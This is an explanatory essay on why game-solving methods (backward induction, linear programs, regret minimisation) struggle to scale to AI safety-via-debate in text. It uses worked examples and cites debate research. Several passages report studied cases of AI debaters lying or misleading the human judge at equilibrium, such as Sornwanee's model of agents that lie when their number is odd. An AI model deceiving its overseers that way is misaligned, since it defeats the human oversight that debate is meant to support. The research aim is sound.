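# Why efficient methods for solving zero-sum games do not scale to debates in text

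## What kind of game is a debate in text, and what would it mean to solve it?

AI safety via debate is a proposal for training AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot check unaided. Two copies of a model argue with each other in writing, a person reads the exchange and picks a winner, and training rewards the copy that won. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They started from the fact that judging is often easier than doing. For example, people who can't do a backflip can still tell a good one from a bad one. But some answers are too hard even to judge, because their flaws are too subtle for a person to spot. The proposal is to have a second AI system point out the flaw, have the first respond, and continue until the point in dispute is simple enough for a person to decide.

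This makes debate a two-player zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. Mathematicians have known since 1928 that every finite game of this kind has a solution, and textbooks contain efficient algorithms for finding one. Whether those algorithms are useful for a debate in text depends on what counts as a solution and how efficiency is measured.

### The rules

A debate runs like this:

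1. Both agents, here Alice and Bob, see a question.
2. Each agent states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides who won.
5. Each agent tries to maximise its own probability of winning.

The two probabilities add up to one, so whatever Alice gains, Bob loses. Strictly, this makes the game constant-sum, but subtracting a half from each payoff makes it zero-sum without changing the players' incentives. Irving and colleagues suggest giving the judge plain instructions, such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." Neither agent is assigned to lie, so both can pick the true answer and compete over who defends it better. After training, a user can stop at step 2 and take the answer, since the purpose of the debates was to train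 the model that gives it.

Their running example is where to go on vacation. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. This continues until one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. The debate follows a single line of argument, and neither agent ever lists everything relevant to Alaska and Bali.

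### A debate small enough to solve by hand

Cut that example down further. The answers are in, each agent has one statement left, and Alice speaks first. She can object that the passport won't arrive, or that Bali's beaches are crowded. Bob can reply that expedited service is quick, or that the beaches are quiet in February. The judge is not perfectly predictable, so suppose that Alice wins with the following probabilities (the numbers are invented):

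| | Bob: expedited service | Bob: quiet in February |
|---|---|---|
| Alice: no passport | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Alice: crowded beaches | 0.7 | 0.2 |

The game tree is a diagram of every possible course of play. Its root is the position before Alice speaks. Two branches leave the root, one for each thing she might say, and each leads to two more, one for each reply. These end in four leaves, which carry the payoffs. Each path from root to leaf is one complete debate, and the text along the path is its transcript. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) draw oversight protocols in general this way, with a message on every branch and the verdict at every leaf.

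A pure strategy is a complete plan that fixes a move for every situation in which a player might have to act. Alice has two pure strategies, and Bob has four because his plan must include a reply to each of the two things Alice might say. As a debate gets longer, the number of pure strategies grows much faster than the number of transcripts. If Alice adds a closing statement, again with two options, the tree grows to eight leaves, one for each transcript. But she now has five positions to plan for (the opening, and one after each of the four possible exchanges), so she has 2⁵ = 32 pure strategies.

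We can solve the two-statement version by backward induction, which means working upward from the leaves. If Alice raises the passport, Bob's best reply is expedited service, which leaves her with a 0.4 probability of winning. If she raises the crowds, his best reply is February, which leaves her with 0.2. So she raises the passport, and the value of the game is 0.4, the expected payoff that Alice can guarantee and that Bob can stop her from exceeding. The two strategies that backward induction produces form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

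If both agents instead write at the same time, Bob no longer knows which objection he is answering. His two possible positions become one information set, a group of positions that the player to move cannot tell apart, so he has two plans instead of four. No pair of pure strategies is stable any more. If Alice is sure to raise the passport, Bob prepares for that. Then she does better with the crowds, so he switches to February, she goes back to the passport, and the cycle repeats.

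Alice and Bob can solve this problem by using mixed strategies, which are probability distributions over pure strategies. If Alice tosses a fair coin to choose between her two objections, she wins with probability 0.55 whatever Bob has prepared. Bob can hold her to 0.55, whichever objection she picks, by preparing the passport reply 70% of the time. Neither can do better by changing strategy alone, so this is the equilibrium, and the value of the game is 0.55. Hiding her statement from Bob raises Alice's probability of winning by 0.15.

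Suppose Bob deviates slightly from his equilibrium strategy and prepares the passport reply only 60% of the time. If Alice is still tossing her coin, she could now improve from 0.55 to 0.60 by always raising the passport. Bob can't gain by changing his strategy against a coin toss. Since neither player can gain more than 0.05 by changing alone, the pair of strategies is an epsilon-equilibrium with epsilon = 0.05. Nobody expects training to reach an exact equilibrium, so in practice, solving a debate means finding a pair of strategies with a small epsilon.

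A language model reads the transcript so far, computes probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word), picks one, and repeats. Game theorists call this a behavioural strategy because it randomises afresh at each information set. A mixed strategy instead picks a complete plan at random before the game starts. *Foundations of Extensive Form Games* (Sakos, 2025) sets out Kuhn's theorem, by which the two kinds of strategy are equivalent if players have perfect recall, meaning they never forget what they knew or did. A debater that can see the whole transcript normally has perfect recall, so one can treat a language model as a mixed strategy. A model that reasons privately and then loses those notes before its next turn would be an exception.

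### What each debater can see

Etessami (2016) defines a game as having perfect information if every information set contains just one position. Apt and Simon, in *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information*, describe the finite case as one where players take turns, each turn offers finitely many moves, play always ends, and everybody knows all the earlier moves. A debate in which the players alternate public statements fits that description.

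Several natural versions of debate lack perfect information. Irving and colleagues consider having the debaters make their statements simultaneously, to remove any advantage from speaking first. They note that the resulting game may be noisier or harder to learn, and that its solutions must in general be described as Nash equilibria rather than optimal play, as with Alice and Bob above. Private knowledge also makes information imperfect. If the question is which restaurant someone should visit, the two debaters may have picked up different clues about that person's tastes. In the model of Holland and colleagues, an agent can also query an outside source, so Alice may have a search result that Bob hasn't seen, even though both have seen the same public statements.

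Irving and colleagues write in a footnote that a model's limited capacity can make a perfect-information game act like an imperfect-information one. Bob can read every word of the transcript, but Alice may have worked out something that Bob lacks the computing power to work out, and for him that is much like a card he can't see. The researchers suggest showing each agent the other's activations (the internal numbers a neural network computes) from earlier turns, which should make a deliberate lie trivial to discover, though not necessarily to refute.

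A debater's limited capacity reduces the set of strategies it can carry out, but does not change the game tree or the information sets, which are defined by the rules of the game. A network that cannot distinguish two long transcripts has to treat them alike. Under that constraint, its best strategy may well be randomised, even where the unconstrained game has a solution without randomness.

### Answering, then arguing

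The 2018 proposal describes the game only in words. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) formalizes it. Chance picks a state of the world, and both debaters see it along with the question. They choose answers simultaneously, then take turns arguing until the dialogue ends. The judge may run one check on the world, and the debaters receive opposite payoffs between −1 and 1. The judge is part of the rules rather than a player, so a judge who interrupts with questions is treated as a source of chance with fixed probabilities.

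This version can be analyzed in two parts, the arguing phase and the answering phase. Once the question, the world and the two answers are fixed, the arguing phase is a game of perfect information, with a value v(a, b) to Alice when she answers a and Bob answers b. Optimal debaters know these values in advance, so they can treat the answering phase as a game played on a table, with Alice's possible answers as rows, Bob's as columns, and v(a, b) in the cells. A coin toss over who argues first makes this game symmetric, with v(a, b) = −v(b, a), so the debate as a whole has value zero.

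Games with hidden moves can be awkward to solve in general, but both halves of a debate belong to well-understood classes that can be solved with simpler techniques. Kovařík and Carey are right about this and take it as good news. But each cell in the table holds the value of an entire arguing phase, so with a hundred candidate answers, somebody has to solve the arguments for 4,950 distinct pairs before the table is useful.

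### Why a solution exists

A debate with a length limit is a finite game, because a vocabulary of V tokens allows only finitely many transcripts of at most L tokens. If the debaters alternate and their moves are public, backward induction proves that an equilibrium exists. It starts at the leaves, which are the finished transcripts, and works back to the root, labeling each position with the best result available to the debater who moves there. Ernst Zermelo published a theorem of this type about chess in 1913. The proof also works when the judge is unpredictable, because each leaf can be labeled with the judge's average verdict.

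Simultaneous turns and private knowledge call for John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928. Let A be a matrix with a row for each of Alice's pure strategies, a column for each of Bob's, and her expected payoffs as entries. Let x and y be their mixed strategies. Then

max over x of (min over y of xᵀAy) = min over y of (max over x of xᵀAy).

The left side is what Alice can secure if she has to announce her mixed strategy first, and the right side is what Bob can hold her to if he has to announce his first. The left side can never exceed the right, and by the theorem they are equal. Their common value is the value of the game. In the simultaneous version of the vacation debate, Alice can secure only 0.4 with pure strategies and Bob can hold her only to 0.7, but with mixed strategies both numbers become 0.55. All equilibria of a zero-sum game have the same value, and Alice's strategy from one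 equilibrium forms an equilibrium with Bob's strategy from any other, so the players never need to agree on which equilibrium to play.

These theorems don't bound the work needed to solve a game. Zermelo's theorem implies that in chess either White can force a win, Black can force a win, or both can force at least a draw, but it doesn't determine which. Backward induction would determine that by visiting every position in the game tree. The minimax theorem applies to a matrix with a row for each of Alice's pure strategies, and she already had 32 in a debate of three statements with two options each.

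### Three claims in one proposal

Irving and colleagues base their case on the claim that, in the debate game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They say that whether this is true in a given setting is an empirical question. If it is true, they hope for several further things, which are easy to confuse with one another.

One hope is that in every Nash equilibrium, both debaters try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. This can fail even when both play perfectly. Kovařík and Carey show how with a toy debate in which the world is a list of features, each argument truthfully reveals one feature, and the judge averages over whatever is still unknown. If each debater gets N arguments and the answer depends on at most N features, equilibrium play yields the truth, because either debater can reveal everything relevant alone. If the answer depends on N + 1 features, equilibrium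 play can fail to yield the truth. For example, the question might be whether an odd number of N + 1 coin flips came up heads. The judge's estimate stays at one half until every flip is revealed, and neither debater can reveal them all alone. The only optimal answer is therefore "one half", which is wrong in every possible world.

Sornwanee (2026), in *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates*, models several agents who commit in turn to one of two answers and then accumulate evidence. The agents mildly prefer the human to be wrong, and the truth is slightly easier to support. By backward induction, they all tell the truth if their number is even and all lie if it is odd. The model is stylised and not quite zero-sum, so it doesn't refute the 2018 claim, but the agents who lie in it are playing optimally. Designers of later protocols aim to prove that debaters are honest at equilibrium.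 Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, count a protocol as successful only if every equilibrium gives correct answers to almost all questions, and Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, seek a guarantee for each question.

The experiment in the 2018 paper also bears on honesty. Two players see a handwritten digit, commit to different claims about what it is, and take turns revealing single pixels to an image classifier that acts as judge. The classifier named the right digit 59.4% of the time when it saw six random pixels. When the players chose the six pixels, the honest player won on 88.9% of images, even though it had to beat all nine possible lies for an image to count as a win. Irving and colleagues did not train these players, however, because the game is small enough to choose each move by direct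 search, simulating 10,000 continuations.

Irving and colleagues also claim that a short debate is evidence about the whole tree of possible arguments. The full reason for an answer may be an exponentially large tree of points and counterpoints, too large to show anyone, but the judge can infer from a single path, chosen by strong opponents, how the rest would have gone. They compare this to Go, where an amateur who could never evaluate the moves can watch two professionals play one game and count the score. They support the claim with an analogy to the complexity class PSPACE, in which they assume optimal play. Under that assumption, the judge needs to read only one transcript because the debaters have already found the best moves. Two weak debaters produce an equally short transcript, but it is mostly evidence about the debaters rather than about the tree.

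The remaining claim is that training can produce strong play. Irving and colleagues hope that some version of gradient descent, which adjusts a network's parameters in many small steps towards higher reward, can find approximate equilibria and remain stable near them. They have in mind self-play, in which a model improves by playing against copies of itself. In 2018 they could point to its successes in Go, chess, shogi and the video game Dota 2, but they acknowledged that they knew of no theory explaining why self-play should settle on optimal play. They also described how it might fail to. Both agents could learn honesty and forget how to expose lies because there are none left to expose, and then one of them could start lying again and win for a while. Nearly optimal play also need not be nearly honest, which they treat as a separate uncertainty.

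They mention how much computation it takes to find an equilibrium only in passing, while considering debates with more than two agents. They note that solving a "tabular" two-player zero-sum game is in P, the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, whereas games with more players require the larger class PPAD. "Tabular" means that the algorithm receives the whole game written out as a table, and the running time is polynomial in the size of that table.

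## How do the efficient methods solve a zero-sum game, and what is their running time measured in?

The two standard ways to write out a game in full are the game tree and the payoff matrix. Both count as "tabular", but the matrix can be vastly larger than the tree, so an algorithm that runs in time polynomial in the size of the matrix may be too slow to be practical even when the tree is small.

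In a toy debate of ten words, Alice and Bob take turns saying one word from a vocabulary of two, starting with Alice. Everything they say is public, and each finished transcript gives Alice some probability of convincing the judge. The game tree has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 leaves, one per transcript. Alice speaks at 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 = 341 positions, so she has 2³⁴¹ pure strategies, or about 10¹⁰². Bob speaks at 682 positions, so he has 2⁶⁸². The payoff matrix therefore has 2¹⁰²³ cells, about 10³⁰⁸, although they contain at most 1,024 different numbers.

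### Backward induction

When every move is public, nobody needs the matrix. Let W(h) be Alice's probability of winning from position h if both sides play perfectly from there. At a finished transcript, W(h) is just the judge's probability of choosing her. Everywhere else,

W(h) = the maximum of W(hw) over all words w, if Alice speaks next,

W(h) = the minimum of W(hw) over all words w, if Bob speaks next,

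where hw is the transcript h with the word w added. Bob has the last word in the ten-word debate, so the calculation begins at the 512 positions where nine words are already down. At each one it keeps the smaller of two leaves. Then it moves up to the 256 positions where Alice speaks ninth and keeps the larger of two results, and so on up to the root. That takes 512 + 256 + … + 1 = 1,023 comparisons. If the program also notes which word won each comparison, it ends up with a complete optimal strategy for both players. A judge who interrupts unpredictably adds positions where the program takes an average instead of a maximum or minimum.

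The program visits each branch once, so its running time is proportional to the size of the tree. Finding only the game's value takes very little memory, because the program can follow one line of argument to the end, back up a word and try the alternative, storing only the current transcript and the best result so far at each point along it. Storing the full strategy takes one entry per decision point.

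All this relies on solving each position separately. As von Stengel (1999) explains in *Computing Equilibria for Two-Person Games*, every position in a perfect-information game is the root of a subgame, a part of the tree that can be solved on its own. This is no longer true when moves are hidden. If Bob can't tell two positions apart, he must reply to both in the same way. His best reply depends on how likely each position is, which depends on how Alice plays higher up in the tree.

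In *Finding Equilibria in Games of No Chance*, Hansen, Miltersen and Sørensen find a player's best pure strategy in time linear in the size of the game tree, even with hidden moves, as long as the players have perfect recall and the game has no chance events. At each of Alice's information sets, their algorithm scores each move by its worst result across the positions she might be in and picks the move with the best score. But the best pure strategy can still be a bad one. Once the game includes chance events, even finding that strategy is NP-hard, so nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for it and most computer scientists believe there isn't one. Letting the players randomise improves the result and also makes the problem easier to solve.

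### A linear program for a payoff matrix

Suppose Alice picks one of two arguments while Bob, who can't see her choice, prepares one of two rebuttals. Her probabilities of winning are:

| | Bob: rebuttal 1 | Bob: rebuttal 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Alice: argument 1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Alice: argument 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Alice's best pure strategy is argument 2, which guarantees her a 0.4 probability of winning. Suppose she instead mixes, picking argument 1 with probability x₁ and argument 2 with probability x₂. She then wins with probability 0.2x₁ + 0.8x₂ if Bob prepares rebuttal 1, and 0.9x₁ + 0.4x₂ if he prepares rebuttal 2. Bob can't do better by mixing against fixed x₁ and x₂, because that would only average these two numbers. So Alice's guarantee is the smaller of the two, and she wants to make it as large as possible.

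"The smaller of two numbers" is not a linear function, but there is a simple way round that. Introduce a new variable v, require it to be no greater than either number, and push it up as far as it will go:

maximise v, subject to 0.2x₁ + 0.8x₂ ≥ v, 0.9x₁ + 0.4x₂ ≥ v, x₁ + x₂ = 1, and x₁, x₂ ≥ 0.

This is a linear program, a problem of maximising or minimising a linear function subject to linear constraints. This one is small enough to solve by hand. Replacing x₂ with 1 − x₁ turns the two winning probabilities into 0.8 − 0.6x₁ and 0.4 + 0.5x₁. As x₁ rises, the first falls and the second grows, so the smaller of them is greatest where they are equal, at x₁ = 4/11. Alice should use argument 1 about 36% of the time, and the value of the game is 32/55, or about 0.58. The best pure strategy would guarantee her a winning probability about 0.18 lower.

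Bob has a linear program of his own. He picks probabilities y₁ and y₂ for his rebuttals and tries to push down a ceiling u on Alice's chances:

minimise u, subject to 0.2y₁ + 0.9y₂ ≤ u, 0.8y₁ + 0.4y₂ ≤ u, y₁ + y₂ = 1, and y₁, y₂ ≥ 0.

Bob should prepare rebuttal 1 with probability 5/11, which gives u = 32/55. The two programs are duals of each other: one uses the matrix's columns and the other uses its rows. No v that Alice can achieve is greater than any u that Bob can achieve. So if an x and a y give v = u, both are optimal, and anyone can verify this with a little multiplication, without knowing how the solver found them.

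For any larger matrix A, the program is still to maximise v subject to Aᵀx ≥ v in every component, where x is a probability distribution. It has one such inequality for each of Bob's pure strategies and one variable for each of Alice's, plus v. The hand calculation only had to make Bob indifferent between his rebuttals because Alice's optimal strategy used both arguments. With a hundred arguments, nobody knows in advance which ones should have positive probability, but a linear programming solver doesn't have to go through all 2¹⁰⁰ − 1 non-empty subsets to find out.

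The connection between games and linear programs is almost as old as linear programming. As von Stengel (2022) recounts in *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality*, George Dantzig described his early ideas on linear programming to John von Neumann in October 1947, and von Neumann explained duality to him. Von Neumann conjectured that duality was equivalent to his minimax theorem. The minimax theorem follows easily from duality. Dantzig's 1951 proof of the converse, that the theorem implies duality, needed an extra assumption, and Ilan Adler closed that gap only in 2013. Adler also showed how to use any algorithm for solving zero-sum games to solve any linear program, so matrix games aren't an easy special case.

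The simplex method moves from corner to corner of the region that satisfies the constraints. It is usually fast, although standard versions are very slow on some contrived inputs. Barrier methods move through the interior of the region and are guaranteed to finish in polynomial time. The linear programming results of 2026 concern how fast a solver can handle a given program, which doesn't help when the program is too big to write down. For the ten-word debate, a running time polynomial in the size of the matrix is polynomial in 10³⁰⁸.

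### Replacing strategies with sequences

Much of that matrix is redundant. A pure strategy fixes a word for every position where Alice might speak, including positions that she has already ruled out with her own earlier words. A reduced strategy leaves those positions blank. In the ten-word debate, it has to cover only 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 positions, one for each combination of replies that Bob might have given so far. This cuts the number of Alice's plans from 2³⁴¹ to 2³¹, about two billion. But she still needs an instruction for every way Bob might reply, and von Stengel's *Extensive Games and the Sequence Form* gives an example in which the number of reduced strategies also grows very quickly with the size of the tree.

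Behavioural strategies are far more compact. Alice needs only 341 probabilities, one for each position where she speaks. But her probability of winning is then a sum of products. To reach a particular leaf, she has to choose the right first word, third word, fifth word and so on, and the probabilities of those choices are multiplied together. Linear programming can't handle products of variables.

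The solution is to treat each product as a variable. A sequence is a list of one player's moves from the start of the game up to some point. The same word counts as a different move if the player says it at a different information set. The realisation probability of a sequence is the product of the player's probabilities for the moves in it. For Alice, this is the probability that she makes all those moves if Bob's moves and the chance events are the ones needed to reach them.

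In the three-statement version of the vacation debate, Alice opens, Bob replies and Alice closes, with two options each time. Suppose Alice opens with the passport 60% of the time. If Bob replies that expedited service is quick, she picks each of her two closing statements with probability 0.5. If he replies that the beaches are quiet in February, she picks them with probabilities 0.25 and 0.75. The realisation probabilities of her two-move sequences are then 0.3 and 0.3 after the expedited-service reply, and 0.15 and 0.45 after the February reply. Each pair adds up to 0.6 because Alice's realisation probabilities don't include the probability that Bob chooses a given reply.

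These sums are the flow constraints. Write x(∅) for the realisation probability of the empty sequence, and σ_h for the sequence of Alice's own moves that leads to her information set h. Then

x(∅) = 1, and x(σ_h) = the sum of x(σ_h c) over all moves c available at h,

with every x at least zero. Any numbers that satisfy these equations describe a real strategy, and every strategy satisfies them. To play the strategy, Alice divides. After the passport and the February reply, she picks her first closing statement with probability 0.15/0.6 = 0.25. The notation σ_h only makes sense if all the positions in an information set follow the same moves of her own, which is where the sequence form needs perfect recall.

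A leaf contributes its payoff, times the probability of any chance events on the way, times the realisation probability of Alice's sequence, times that of Bob's. Adding up the leaves gives xᵀAy, just as before, except that the rows and columns of A now stand for sequences instead of pure strategies. Write Alice's flow constraints as Ex = e and Bob's as Fy = f. Against a fixed x, Bob's problem is to minimise xᵀAy subject to Fy = f and y ≥ 0. Farina (2023), in *Computation of Nash equilibria in two-player zero-sum extensive-form games*, goes through the trick that turns this into a single program. By duality, Bob's minimum equals the maximum of fᵀv subject to Fᵀv ≤ Aᵀx. Now both players' problems are maximisations, and one can merge them:

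maximise fᵀv, subject to Ex = e, Fᵀv ≤ Aᵀx, and x ≥ 0.

Its dual gives Bob's strategy:

minimise eᵀu, subject to Fy = f, Eᵀu ≥ Ay, and y ≥ 0.

The vector v has one component for the value of the whole game and one for each of Bob's information sets. An information set's component is the payoff to which Bob can hold Alice from there on, weighted by how likely she and chance are to bring him there. For each of his moves at that set, an inequality limits the component to at most the sum of the payoffs at any leaves where that move is his last and the components of any later information sets of his that the move leads to. Together, these inequalities express backward induction for Bob, with Alice's strategy left as an unknown.

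In the ten-word debate, Alice has 683 sequences, which are the empty one and two for each of her 341 positions. Bob has 1,365. The linear program has 1,366 variables, 342 equations and 1,365 inequalities, and its payoff matrix contains at most 1,024 nonzero entries, one for each leaf. A laptop can solve this almost instantly. Since the debate is public, backward induction can solve it with 1,023 comparisons, so the linear program is unnecessary. But the sequence form still works when there are hidden moves or private knowledge, and backward induction does not. Farina's example is Kuhn poker, a tiny card game in which each player sees one card. Its matrix of reduced strategies is 27 by 64, whereas the sequence form needs only 12 sequences per player. In the experiments that von Stengel, van den Elzen and Talman report in *Computing Normal Form Perfect Equilibria for Extensive Two-Person Games*,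 only the sequence form remained tractable for larger games.

Researchers discovered this idea more than once. Romanovsky (1962) published *Reduction of a game with complete memory to a matricial game* as three pages in a Soviet journal, and English-speaking game theorists overlooked it for decades. Daphne Koller and Nimrod Megiddo found a polynomial-time method in 1992, using sequences for one player but pure strategies for the other. Their method involved an exponentially long list of inequalities, which it generated only as the solver needed them. In 1994 they and Bernhard von Stengel published an efficient linear programming version, and von Stengel (1996) developed the approach in *Efficient Computation of Behavior Strategies*. According to Miltersen and Sørensen in *Computing a quasi-perfect equilibrium of a two-player game*, AI researchers had used it on poker games with millions of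 information sets by 2007.

An equilibrium strategy guarantees the value of the game, but it may not exploit an opponent's mistakes. Miltersen and Sørensen quote an example from Koller and Avi Pfeffer, who had implemented the algorithm. A player who can count on winning $1 and follows the computed strategy may still play for the dollar after the opponent makes a blunder that offers $10,000. In a debate, Alice could follow an equilibrium strategy and let Bob get away with an obvious falsehood, provided that she still wins as often as the strategy guarantees. Backward induction avoids this problem because it finds the best word at every position, including those that only a blunder could reach. Miltersen and Sørensen show how to rule out such behaviour in games with hidden information too, still in polynomial time, by forcing the solver to give every sequence a tiny positive probability.

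A language model debater that loses its private notes between turns doesn't have perfect recall. Hansen and colleagues recount that Koller and Megiddo proved that finding an optimal strategy in a two-player game without perfect recall is NP-hard. Solving that kind of debate would not be easy even with the whole game tree in memory.

### Learning from regret

Linear programming treats a game as one system of constraints. Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) instead plays the game against itself repeatedly and adjusts the strategies after each round. Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues introduced CFR in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (2007), and much of the progress in computer poker has come from methods based on it.

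The basic rule, called regret matching, is easiest to see in the two-argument debate. Alice's regret for an argument is how much more she would have won by always using it than she actually won. She keeps a running total of regret for each argument and plays those with positive totals in proportion to the totals. If no total is positive, she picks at random.

In the first round, both players choose between their two options with equal probability, and Alice wins with probability 0.575. Always using argument 1 would have given her 0.55 and always using argument 2 would have given her 0.6, so her regrets are −0.025 and +0.025, and in the second round she uses only argument 2. Bob follows the same rule and prepares only rebuttal 1, so Alice wins with probability 0.8. Bob's regret for not preparing rebuttal 2 then rises, and by round four he prepares only that rebuttal. By round six, Alice has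 switched entirely to argument 1. The strategies keep shifting back and forth from round to round, but Alice's average probability of using argument 1 approaches 4/11, and Bob's average probability of preparing rebuttal 1 approaches 5/11.

If each player's average regret is at most ε after T rounds, then nothing Alice could play against Bob's average strategy would beat her actual average result by more than ε, and nothing Bob could play against her average strategy would lower that result by more than ε. Each average strategy is therefore within 2ε of a best reply to the other, so the pair is a 2ε-equilibrium. Regret matching and multiplicative weights are two rules that drive average regret to zero.

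In a game tree, one could apply regret matching to whole pure strategies, but the ten-word debate would then require 2³⁴¹ running totals for Alice alone. Zinkevich and colleagues found a way to keep separate totals at each information set. In every round, the algorithm goes through the tree using the current strategies and calculates, for each information set I and each action a available there,

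r(I, a) = π₋ᵢ(I) × [u(I, a) − u(I)].

Here u(I) is the player's expected payoff from I onwards under the current strategies, and u(I, a) is what it would be if the player always chose a at I. The factor π₋ᵢ(I) is the probability that the opponent and chance would bring play to I if the player did everything possible to get there. This assumption is what makes the regret "counterfactual". Without it, a position that Alice currently avoids would get no weight, and she would never find out that her play there had improved enough to make it worth visiting, a point that *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes about the choice of weights. The algorithm adds r(I, a) to a running total R(I, a), and the next strategy at I is regret matching on those totals:

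the probability of a at I = R⁺(I, a) divided by the sum of R⁺(I, b) over all actions b,

where R⁺ is R with negative values replaced by zero. If every total is zero or negative, all actions get equal probability.

The final answer is again an average, which weights each round's probabilities at I by πᵢ(I), the probability that the player's own moves lead there. Suppose Alice reaches some closing position 90% of the time under one round's strategy and 10% of the time under another's, counting only her own choices. What she planned to say there in the first of these rounds then counts nine times as much. In the sequence form, this means averaging the realisation probabilities and then dividing to recover the probability of each move. An unweighted average of the move probabilities could describe a strategy that nobody had come close to playing.

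Zinkevich and colleagues prove that a player's overall regret is at most the sum of the positive counterfactual regrets, so reducing each one separately is enough. Their bound on player i's average regret after T rounds is

Δ × |Iᵢ| × √|Aᵢ| / √T,

where Δ is the range of payoffs, |Iᵢ| the number of the player's information sets and |Aᵢ| the largest number of actions at any of them. The proof requires perfect recall. *No-Regret Learning in Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Recall* (2012) explains that, without it, small regret at each information set no longer guarantees small regret overall.

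For the ten-word debate, the bound is 341√2/√T for Alice and 682√2/√T for Bob. To guarantee a 0.01-equilibrium, both bounds must be below 0.005, which takes about 37 billion rounds, each with a full pass through the tree. Backward induction gets the exact answer in one pass. The bound is a worst case, and CFR normally does far better. But halving ε quadruples the number of rounds in the guarantee, whereas the number of steps some linear programming methods need grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε.

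Zinkevich and colleagues tested the method on two-player limit Texas hold'em, which has about 9 × 10¹⁷ game states. They grouped similar hands together to make a simplified game with 1.65 × 10¹² states and 57 million information sets. In each round, the algorithm dealt the cards at random and updated only the 6,378 information sets that the deal made possible. Two billion rounds took less than 14 days on four processors. Within the simplified game, the resulting strategy could lose at most 2.2 thousandths of a small bet per hand to a perfect opponent, while a player who folds every hand loses 750 thousandths. After 200 million rounds, the figure was below 13 thousandths, even though the algorithm had visited each state fewer than 2.5 times on average. These limits don't apply to real hold'em, where an opponent can exploit differences between hands that the simplified game treats as the same.

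Later versions are faster. One of these, described in the survey and called CFR+, resets any negative running total to zero after each update. An action that did badly for a thousand rounds can then be chosen again as soon as it starts to do well, without first having to make up for its earlier losses.

### Why linear programs run out of memory

Poker researchers preferred CFR mostly because it needs less memory, even though the sequence form is compact and linear programs converge quickly. As Zhang and Sandholm (2020) explain in *Sparsified Linear Programming for Zero-Sum Equilibrium Finding*, a standard linear programming solver needs the payoff matrix A written out explicitly, and A can have a nonzero entry for every leaf of the tree. CFR can calculate payoffs from the rules as it goes, so it stores only a few numbers for each action at each information set. *Solving zero-sum extensive-form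 games with arbitrary payoff uncertainty models* (2019) also notes that CFR can generate the tree as it goes without storing it. CFR still has to walk through the tree, and according to *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021), each round takes a single traversal.

When information is public, this makes little difference. Each information set is a single position, so there are about as many sequences as leaves and the payoff matrix is nearly empty. Private information makes the number of leaves grow faster than the number of sequences. Suppose that before the ten-word debate, Alice and Bob each run a private search that returns one of 100 possible results. There are 10,000 combinations of results, so the tree now has 10.24 million leaves. But each player knows only their own result, so each has only 100 times as many decision points as before. Together they have about 205,000 sequences,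 and the linear program has to store about 50 payoffs per sequence. With 1,000 possible results each, it would have to store about 500.

Zhang and Sandholm measured the effect on endgames from no-limit Texas hold'em. One of them had 95,220 sequences but 58.7 million nonzero payoffs. The simplex method needed 5.6 gigabytes and 48 minutes to solve it, and on a similar endgame it failed to finish within the one-hour limit. Their algorithm factored the payoff matrix into a product of two much sparser matrices, which took 145 seconds and reduced the 58.7 million nonzero entries to 740,218. Simplex then solved the game in about six minutes using 259 megabytes, less than half the memory of a CFR program specialised for poker. Given the same total time, that program reached an error of about 2 × 10⁻⁴ big blinds (the standard unit of betting), while simplex reached an error below 10⁻⁷. *Fast Payoff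 Matrix Sparsification Techniques for Structured Extensive-Form Games* (2021) improved the factoring and reported exact solutions to all eight endgames it tested.

So people preferred CFR partly because of how they happened to store the matrix. On a version of Battleship with 640,000 sequences and a sparse payoff matrix, a barrier solver took 1.5 seconds and CFR took over an hour. But factoring works so well in poker because the stronger hand wins at the showdown, which gives the payoffs a very regular pattern. A judge's verdicts may lack this pattern, since whether Alice's search result beats Bob's may depend on how each of them described their own result. In that case, factoring may not compress the matrix.

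### From the rules to the tree

Sequence-form programs and CFR need resources that grow polynomially with the size of the game tree, and backward induction takes time proportional to it. But a debate is given as a set of rules, not as a tree. The rules might specify ten words, each chosen from two options, with alternating turns and a judge. Changing "ten" to "forty" barely alters the length of the rules, but it multiplies the number of leaves by 2³⁰, to about 1.1 trillion. An algorithm whose running time is linear in the size of the tree then takes about a billion times as long. Each leaf also needs a payoff, which in a debate is a verdict on a complete transcript. At five minutes per verdict, a person would need 85 hours to judge even the 1,024 debates of the ten-word game.

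Going from the rules to a list of pure strategies therefore involves two exponential expansions, first from the rules to the tree and then from the tree to the strategies. The sequence form removes only the second, so Alice's strategy in the ten-word debate needs 683 variables instead of 10¹⁰². CFR avoids storing the tree, but in a public debate it still stores numbers for every position, because each position is its own information set.

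In the table below, n is the number of positions in the tree, N_A and N_B are the numbers of pure strategies available to Alice and Bob, and ε is the error the user will accept. The CFR entries are for the basic version, without sampling.

| Method | Where it works | Input size | Time | Memory | Ten-word debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backward induction | Public moves | n | Proportional to n | Depth of the tree for the value; one entry per decision point for the strategies | 1,023 comparisons |
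| Linear program on the payoff matrix | Any finite zero-sum game | N_A × N_B | Polynomial in N_A × N_B | The whole matrix | About 10³⁰⁸ payoffs |
| Linear program on the sequence form | Hidden moves, with perfect recall | n | Polynomial in n | One entry per sequence, plus up to one per leaf | 1,366 variables, 1,024 payoffs |
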